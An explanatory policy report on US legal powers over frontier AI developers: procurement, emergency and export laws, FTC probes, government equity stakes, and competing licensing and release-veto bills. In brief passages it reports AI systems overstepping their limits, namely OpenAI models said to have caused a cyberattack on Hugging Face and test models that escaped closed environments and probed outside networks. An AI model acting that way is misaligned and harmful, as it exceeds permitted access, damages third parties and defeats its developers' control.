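Anthropic kept its two bans. The Pentagon could stop doing business with Anthropic but did not force it to sign, and Anthropic had enough private customers to accept the loss. A company that depended on defence contracts would have found refusal much harder. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Even Lin agreed with the Pentagon on that narrow point, leaving it free to drop Claude through ordinary procurement.

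Purchasing also gives the government influence over companies that never go to court. Hegseth's January instruction applies to every Pentagon contract for AI services, so any developer that wants the work must accept "any lawful use" or negotiate wording that satisfies both sides, as OpenAI says it did. The government can therefore control a product's terms without a new law, and here it used that power to remove a developer's safety limits.

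The dispute left open whether a company can stop supplying the government immediately. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the six-month phase-out, and Hegseth said the company would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic had already offered an orderly handover, so neither man had to identify a law that could require it to continue.

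## Other powers and bargains available without a new law

Officials could also use laws on foreign emergencies, atomic secrets, foreign investors and consumer protection, though Congress wrote none of them with AI companies in mind. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, reviewed these laws. It concluded that existing law could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier AI, but that several statutes could each support part of one. It ranked the Defense Production Act and export controls as the most useful, and those were the two that officials used or threatened to use two years later.

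### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or a foreign national. He must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. By 2024 the Act was the only or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976 under the National Emergencies Act.

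The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the government could use the Act to make American developers pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, or to make foreign developers meet security rules before selling in the United States. The Act might not cover an American company that trained a model for its own use or sold it only to Americans. Congress also exempted "informational materials" from the Act, and Legion relied on that exemption when it sued over the June order. The Institute thought it unclear whether the exemption covers model weights sent overseas.

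President Biden used the Act in the same October 2023 order that required reports on large training runs. His letter to Congress (White House, *House Document 118-75*, 2023) relied on an emergency declared years earlier over foreign cyberattacks, so he did not have to declare a new one for AI. The Commerce Department then proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a powerful model for use in cyberattacks. The Institute found that the proposal was much less controversial than the reporting rules for American developers.

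Another emergency power might apply to domestic activity. In a war or national emergency, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves. A lawyer might stretch this to cover the computers in a data centre, but the Institute doubted that courts would accept the argument. The section concerns devices that could help with navigation, and no president has used it.

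### Patents and atomic secrets

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. The order can apply to private inventors who have never worked for the government, but only if they apply for a patent.

AI companies have little reason to apply for patents. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that progress in AI comes mostly from better data, more computing power and know-how, which are hard to define as inventions. Patent law also excludes abstract ideas, such as a bare description of a new algorithm. Companies therefore protect their work mainly as trade secrets, and a secrecy order would not reach most of what makes a frontier model valuable.

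The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, which it calls "Restricted Data", whether or not anyone has filed an application. A capable model might work out some of this data from public sources. The Energy Department could therefore declare that any model failing certain safety criteria is likely to produce Restricted Data, which would bring the model under the existing permit rules. The Attorney General could then ask a court to stop a developer that had no permit.

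The Institute thought this somewhat unlikely. The government might struggle to show in advance that a developer had reason to believe its model would harm the United States or help a foreign state. The argument also depends on a link to nuclear weapons, so it would be a poor basis for controlling a model whose main danger was hacking or biology. The Act may be more useful as a template for new legislation. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats it as a precedent for classifying AI research, but argues that the authority would have to come from Congress.

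### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. A 2018 law also lets it review some smaller foreign investments that don't give the investor control, including investments in critical technology such as AI. On its advice, presidents blocked six deals between 2012 and 2024, all involving Chinese buyers.

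The committee more often negotiates conditions on a deal than blocks it. It can require a company to keep sensitive technology or Americans' data in the country, and it may ask to vet board members. A company that dislikes the terms can abandon the deal, so the committee has influence over AI companies only when they want foreign money. Bostrom's plan to sell shares in AI companies around the world could give the committee more deals to review.

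### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh the injury. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters. The FTC can also demand confidential information to study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In 2024 it used this power to examine the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made with OpenAI and Anthropic.

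The FTC's earlier cases over data security show how it could regulate AI developers one at a time. Most ended in settlements in which the company agreed to follow specified security practices and accept outside audits. In several cases the company also had to delete models it had developed with illegally collected data. An order to delete a frontier model would be more drastic than Lutnick's June letter, which he could withdraw.

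In summer 2026 the FTC began investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible harm to consumers. In July OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October the FTC formally demanded documents from both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

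The FTC would have to connect any safety failure to consumers. The victim of the July attack was another company, so the FTC might find it easier to show that a developer had misled customers about its safeguards. Relying on deception claims could discourage companies from making public safety promises, because a company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception. The Institute also cited commentators who considered consumer law an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development. At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

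### Constitutional limits

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to seize the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution. According to *Trump's December 11, 2025 AI Order*, the lasting part of the case is Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He argued that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when Congress opposes it.

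A president who used emergency economic powers to block a foreign sale would have a much better case than one who seized an AI company without a statute. A court judging a seizure might note that Congress had let the old requisition power lapse. In recent years the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political significance. A national licensing system built on the Atomic Energy Act would probably fail that test.

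Even with a statute, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property, and Musser argues that they are often the only legal protection AI companies have. Seizing a leading developer's model weights could therefore be extremely expensive. A confidential government test would be easier to defend, because a company loses a trade secret when the public learns it, and a confidential test would not make it public. The law is unsettled, since courts have rarely decided such cases, and the government may not have to pay for property it takes in an emergency.

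The outcomes of free-speech claims are harder to predict. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software, and they have held that source code can be protected speech. The Institute for Law & AI thought restrictions on model weights would be easier to defend, because weights tell a computer what to do and no human can read them. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the people who design AI systems have speech rights in how they design them. On that view, an order to change a model's answers would raise a constitutional problem even if an order to restrict access to its weights did not.

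### Shares that pay and shares with a veto

These limits matter much less when a company agrees to the government's demands. Truman seized the mills against their owners' wishes, but the Trump administration has obtained its shares with the companies' formal consent. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that a company that has just agreed to a deal is unlikely to challenge it in court. A competitor or a shareholder whose stake had shrunk might sue, but both would face procedural obstacles.

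The arrangements differ greatly in how much control they give the government.

| Arrangement | Government's holding | Say over decisions | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel | A golden share | Reported veto over matters such as moving the company abroad, cutting planned investment or relocating jobs | In force |
| Intel | About 9.9 per cent of the shares | No board seat | In force |
| OpenAI | 5 per cent, under a reported proposal | None reported | Under discussion |
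| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | 50 per cent of the largest AI companies | Voting shares and seats on the board | Needs an Act of Congress |

The golden share in US Steel came out of a CFIUS review. The administration would not let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company without it. CFIUS reviews exist to protect national security, but the share also helped to save jobs. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

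A golden share in an AI company could cover other decisions, such as publishing model weights or moving data centres abroad. It could even let the government veto deployments without a new law or a published standard. To get a golden share, the government would need to offer something the company wanted, such as approval for a foreign investment.

Intel also needed relief from the government because it had fallen behind on building factories and might have had to return money it had received under a 2022 law to support chipmaking. The Commerce Department instead paid the remaining money early and released Intel from most of its obligations, and Intel's board gave the government the shares. The Biden administration had decided against asking for equity, partly because chipmakers that were not in trouble would probably have refused the money.

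The government could influence Intel without a board seat. Days before the deal, Trump had called on its chief executive to resign. A president can put that kind of pressure on a company even if the government owns no shares in it, so formal shareholder rights give an incomplete picture of his control.

### The talks on shares in AI companies

White House officials had discussed a government stake with Sam Altman for more than a year before Trump confirmed the idea in June 2026, according to CNBC reporting cited in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI would donate the shares to a fund, which could pay dividends to American households. Trump described it as making the public "a partner with the companies". In July, CoinGape cited a source who said that Anthropic had held no such talks with the administration.

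At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI is seeking, 5 per cent of the company would be worth $70 billion, or a little over $500 for each of the roughly 130 million American households. A fund that paid out only its returns would give each household far less per year. The proposal might make OpenAI more popular, but it would not spread much of the wealth from AI. As reported, it would give the government no new power over how OpenAI trains or releases its models.

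Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government could then use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful and promote others. Owning half the shares would bring it close to total nationalization.

Congress would have to pass the bill, and the companies would almost certainly sue. Huddleston and DeHaven, citing their colleague Ilya Somin, argue that taking half of a company's stock without payment is confiscation, whatever the law calls it. Sanders's case would rest on Congress's power to tax, and a court would have to decide whether a levy this large, paid in shares, counts as a tax. Trump said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on some of the economics.

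### The free-market objection

The R Street Institute and Cato both argue that the government should not own any stake in AI companies. R Street worries mainly about competition, because officials with a stake in some companies would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and companies would spend more effort pleasing politicians. Cato's Huddleston and DeHaven compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996 and ask what would have happened if the government had chosen MySpace or Yahoo as its champion.

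They also doubt that a deal is voluntary when the government buys a company's products, investigates it under competition law and approves its data centres. The R Street Institute adds that officials who can influence a company's decisions could also influence its models' answers. It prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

The danger of political control is greatest with a golden share or Sanders's voting stock. A purely financial stake creates a conflict of interest, because a regulator may hesitate to lower its value. If OpenAI gave the government 5 per cent now, the government would become a part-owner of a company that the FTC is investigating. It would also gain financially from quick releases, which would give officials a reason not to delay a dangerous model.

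Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, agrees with much of this concern but thinks it is manageable. He would put the shares in a public fund separate from the agencies that regulate or buy AI, and limit or suspend their voting rights. Companies would remain fully subject to competition law and safety rules. He argues that a small stake could cost companies less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up.

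The government would compare these powers and bargains with a takeover. jhallard (2026), who did technical work at a frontier company for several years, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that AI laboratories are much more fragile than steel foundries. That supports Cheng and Katzke's view that lesser measures are cheaper than a takeover. The R Street Institute rejects the comparison because it considers taxes and general rules a sufficient alternative to both takeovers and lesser measures.

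The comparison is also less persuasive while a takeover is unlikely. Trump firmly rejected nationalizing the leading laboratories in his interview about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. Because these deals cost little, the government may make more of them. By late 2026 the second Trump administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

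## Proposals to license training and let a regulator block release

In 2026 officials delayed or stopped models through export letters and informal requests, without a law written for the purpose. Several members of Congress want such a law, and so do OpenAI and Anthropic, although they disagree about how much power it should give the government.

The proposals involve two powers that people often confuse. A training licence is permission that a developer must hold before starting a training run above a set size or capability. A deployment veto is a government power to forbid or halt a model's release. A regulator deciding on a licence has no finished model to test, so it can judge only the size of the run, the developer's security and plans, and how the developer's earlier models turned out. A veto lets the regulator consider test results, but it cannot prevent the model from being stolen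 or used internally before the decision. Most of the recent bills contain a milder version of one power or the other.

### The proposals of 2023

Both ideas came up in May 2023 at a hearing of a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican. Sam Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. A witness from IBM preferred to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

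That September Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. Congress never acted on the framework, and the bill the two senators introduced in 2025 would require much less.

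### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, applies to AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start the training run.

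The bill would require the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days of enactment. Its staff would run classified tests to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, deception of the people running the model, use as a weapon by an enemy, and threats to critical infrastructure. They also include serious damage to civil liberties, competition and "healthy labor markets", which a laboratory test can hardly measure. The definition of loss of control is very loose, and would technically include a chatbot that ignored a request for a short answer, because it covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions.

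The bill would require every covered developer to take part and to hand over, on request, a model's code, training data, weights and training details. Nobody could release a covered model without meeting these duties. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

But the bill sets no standard that a model has to pass. Programme staff would report the risks they found to the developer, which could then release the model anyway. The ban on release would therefore apply to a company that withheld information about a safe model, but not to one that handed everything over and then released a dangerous model. Officials might still get an informal veto, because the bill gives them no deadline and lets them request whatever they need to carry out the programme. A developer that released a model while a request was outstanding would risk the daily fine. The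 bill contains no appeal procedure, though a company could probably sue under general administrative law. Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to become an active one, and notes that it provides no new money.

The programme would also have to prepare options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The bill defines this as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people in most fields, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. A separate plan, due within 360 days and updated every year, would recommend standards, licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. The bill would give officials the companies' most valuable data while they prepared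 these proposals, but Congress would have to pass another law to act on them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. A year later, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about the dangers of the companies' products, Hawley and Blumenthal asked the leaders of Congress for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past the November elections.

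Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that some sceptical Republicans might help them. Trump could veto whatever they pass, and he has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Experience in the states also suggests that mild bills have a better chance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

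### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same day as the June order, would make testing compulsory but let developers decide whether to release their models. Congress would first give CAISI permanent legal status, more money and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then have to publish the findings and explain what it had done about them.

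CAISI could not approve or block a release. Congress would set a time limit for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. That would protect companies from a slow agency, but they would also lose nothing if CAISI stayed small and overworked.

This is far weaker than the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023. OpenAI argues that a new institution should build up expertise before it gets more duties, which is reasonable for a body as small as CAISI. Published warnings could also have some effect, because a company that ignored one would find it hard to defend itself in court after an accident, and OpenAI says it does not want a blanket exemption from liability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated critique that borrows the blueprint's title,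 objects that most of what the system needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

### Anthropic's power to block

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's paper, and two days before Lutnick's letter took its newest models offline. It argues that the government needs some way to block or deter dangerous releases. Under the framework, Anthropic (2026) would regulate a company that meets both of these conditions:

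- it develops models that need more than 10²⁵ operations to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The duties concern biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of those dangers worse. Companies would have to test their models for these risks, publish a risk report at least every six months, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to begin regularly hiring an independent evaluator, who would publish a review.

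Anthropic then lists possible ways to enforce this and leaves lawmakers to choose among them. A government agency could step in when it found one of four violations:

- the company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or not independent;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the risk assessment or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

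The agency could seek fines, or a ban on releasing more covered models until the company corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to sue for any of these remedies, with temporary measures available if a catastrophe was imminent. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, and require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

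The Institute for Security and Technology likens the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. The framework is looser, though, because the evaluator would examine a company's models regularly but not necessarily before each launch. If lawmakers adopted the limit on the agency's own judgement, officials who knew from intelligence that a model was dangerous could do nothing when the evaluator had followed the rules and missed the danger.

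In October 2026 *Politico* reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend a model, a restriction Anthropic had an interest in after its experience in June.

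The draft is narrower than the framework, though Anthropic says it represents the framework's proposals. The danger now has to be imminent, and automated research is no longer a ground for action. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June Anthropic had said Congress should override state law only if it enacted a federal system at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a bill already before the House.

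### The FRONTIER Act

Bullock was comparing Anthropic's draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Under their bill, nobody would need permission to start a training run, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets the same figures for casualties and damage as Anthropic's draft.

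A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan adds that the developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and that the developer could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The fine for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day.

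These rules would correct several faults of the June order by requiring the Secretary to state the basis for the restriction and the conditions for lifting it. They would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could avoid them by giving a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick cited. Time limits might not help much either. Lutnick's controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill a company could still lose its product and get it back before a judge ruled.

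Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, based on the probability and size of each. That test could allow the release of very dangerous models. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, and a developer could plausibly claim that the model's contribution to medicine would save more.

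In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier version of the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. The bill as introduced still overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

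The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, and would require companies to build the technical means to obey (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators also wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws.

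### A real training licence

Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's authorization to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

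The licensing system would begin with a pause that lasted until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above the threshold, generally 10²⁵ operations, or deploy one that was not yet public (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

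An unwilling president could make the pause last for years by not staffing the department, which may be an advantage for people who want a halt. The bill is in committee, and its sponsors would need a very different Congress and president to pass it. It still shows how far a real training licence goes beyond what Hawley and Blumenthal now propose.

### The European Commission's power

The European Union already has a law of this kind, the AI Act, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Developers need no approval to train or release such a model, but they must test it, reduce serious risks,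 report incidents and protect the weights.

The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, and it can demand access to the model. If necessary, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, to restrict the model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but refusing can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers in them binding. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

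This power applies after release, like the last remedy on Anthropic's list, and only within the EU, so a company facing a restriction could keep selling everywhere else. The American bills would bind the company itself, so an order under the FRONTIER Act could stop a model worldwide.

### One model under each set of rules

Suppose an American company earned $10 billion last year and has spent $20 billion on AI over three years. In January it starts training a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and it plans to release the model on 1 July. In May its staff find that, without its safeguards, the model can shut down a regional power grid by itself. The company believes the safeguards will prevent this.

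Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company would have needed authorization to start training in January, and it could not have started at all during the initial pause. Every other scheme would have let the training go ahead.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Energy Department staff could request information from January onward and the model's weights in the spring. After they reported the danger, the company could still release the model on 1 July if it had answered all their requests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI might recommend stronger safeguards or a delay, but the company could publish its reasons for disagreeing and release the model anyway.

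Under Anthropic's draft bill, the outcome would depend on when the evaluator visited. A visit in March would have been too early to find the problem. If an evaluator concluded in June that the safeguards failed, government lawyers would have to persuade a judge within a few weeks that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator could look at any time, and the Secretary could serve a provisional order without going to court. That order could also bar the company's own staff from using the model. An order served on 1 July would lapse by 15 August unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order.

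The Commission would have known about the model since January and could evaluate it. If the Commission asked the company to restrict the model in Europe and the company refused, the largest possible fine would be about $300 million.

| Scheme | Who tests, and by when | Who can stop the release | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department; no deadline | Nobody, if the developer has cooperated | None in the bill |
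| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, before release, within a legal time limit | Nobody | No decision to appeal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluator, periodically | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A court decides from the start |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed evaluator, with access at any time | Commerce Secretary | Fast hearing, then federal courts |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New AI department, before release | The department, after an initial pause that applies to everyone | During the pause, only a challenge to the law itself |
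| EU AI Act | AI Office or its experts; no fixed date | European Commission, in the EU only | EU courts |

Representative Gottheimer's November bill, with its compulsory NSA review, would set stricter requirements at release than any of these proposals except the Sanders–Casar bill.

### Newcomers and established companies

Critics have objected since 2023 that licensing would protect the companies that already lead. A large company can pay for lawyers and evaluators, and withstand months of delay, far more easily than a start-up can. How much this matters depends on the stage at which the government intervenes and on who has to comply.

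Anthropic's framework would exempt companies below its revenue and spending limits, and the FRONTIER Act would impose its heaviest duties only on the very largest, so start-ups would avoid most of the cost. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no revenue or spending test. A small firm that substantially modified an open model above the threshold would have to hand over the same materials as OpenAI and would face the same minimum fine of $1 million a day. That is less than 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year, but it would put a start-up out of business.

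A training licence would be hardest on newcomers. They would have to convince officials before they had a product to sell or a record of safe models, and their investors would have to wait too. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would also favour the leading companies. The Standard describes a ban on new training and new releases but no withdrawal of existing models, so these companies could keep selling what they had while nobody else could catch up. Sanders might accept this in order to stop the race, but it would seem inconsistent with his attacks on the industry's power.

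### Open and foreign models

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill treats publishing a model's weights as a release, so developers of open models would have to take part. That would help with new American models but not with weights people had already downloaded, and American officials would have trouble collecting a daily fine from a Chinese laboratory with no assets in the United States.

To deal with copying, the FRONTIER Act would extend an order against a model to modified versions and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so a stranger running a downloaded copy on rented computers would probably not be covered. OpenAI has made a much more limited proposal, that federal agencies should not use frontier models without a recognised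 safety evaluation.

The European rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so the Commission could act against a Chinese developer that wanted European customers. Like the Americans, the Commission has trouble controlling weights that are already public.

A strict American veto could push some users towards unreviewed foreign models, much as five senators warned in August. This objection is stronger when foreign models are nearly as good, and weaker when the danger comes from an ability that only the leading American models have. In that case, even a delay of a few months would give defenders time to fix the flaws the model could exploit.

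### Use inside the company

A company can use a model for months before releasing it, and AP reports that leading models now write their companies' own code. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines release as giving access to someone outside the company. Officials could test a model in internal use, but could not stop the company from using it. OpenAI proposes that certified assessors regularly examine powerful models in internal use and report to CAISI, which also could not intervene. The European Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market.

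Anthropic's framework requires companies to include internal models in their risk reports if these are substantially riskier than the public ones. The remedies it lists all concern deployment, but it does not specify whether deployment includes internal use. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and allow the Secretary to suspend that use.

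This gap is serious because some recent failures happened before release. Business Today mentions test models that escaped from closed environments and probed outside networks, and a deployment veto would have come too late to stop them. The FRONTIER Act could stop such a model while it was still in the company, but only if somebody noticed the danger and told the Secretary. The evaluator would also see mostly what was in the company's own records.

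## Inspectors and evaluators inside the companies

An embedded overseer is an inspector or evaluator who works inside a company with standing access but answers to someone else. Such a person is more likely to notice a dangerous model before release than an agency that waits for documents. Cheng and Katzke cite the resident inspector at a nuclear plant as a precedent. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting overseers they chose themselves, who come from private organisations and have no government powers.

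### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, began posting inspectors permanently at plants in the late 1970s. It expanded the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and it normally keeps at least two inspectors at each site. They are federal employees and report to the NRC's regional offices. The plant's operator must give them a rent-free office and the same immediate access as its regular employees. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming.

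Resident inspectors watch the control room, follow maintenance work and read the plant's internal reports of faults. They cannot order a reactor to shut down themselves, but they can take a problem to the regional office, and the NRC can issue the order. Each licence also sets limits beyond which the operator must shut down without waiting for an order. The NRC publishes its inspection reports. It generally moves inspectors to another site after seven years at most, so that they don't start to side with the people they inspect.

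The system failed at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the high-pressure water. The inspectors on site knew that boric acid was fouling air coolers and clogging filters, but they did not trace it to its source. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion and had worked from inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant.

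In autumn 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor for inspection by the end of the year, because similar plants had developed cracks. They then let it run until February 2002. The commission's inspector general found that they did so largely to save the company money.

### Examiners at large banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, and many of these examiners have worked for years in the banks' offices. They can look at any of a bank's records and question its officers under oath. If they find a weakness, they normally tell the bank privately to fix it. Their agencies can go further by ordering a bank to stop a practice, removing its executives or limiting its growth. The Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing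 in 2018, and the limit lasted until 2025.

The OCC rotates the lead examiner at a large bank about every five years. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Examination reports are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own. Regulators fear that a public warning could start a run on the bank.

Having many examiners does not guarantee that they will find problems. The OCC had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a trading unit in London lost about $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its reports to the OCC. It also found that the examiners had not followed up on notices they received that the unit was breaking its risk limits.

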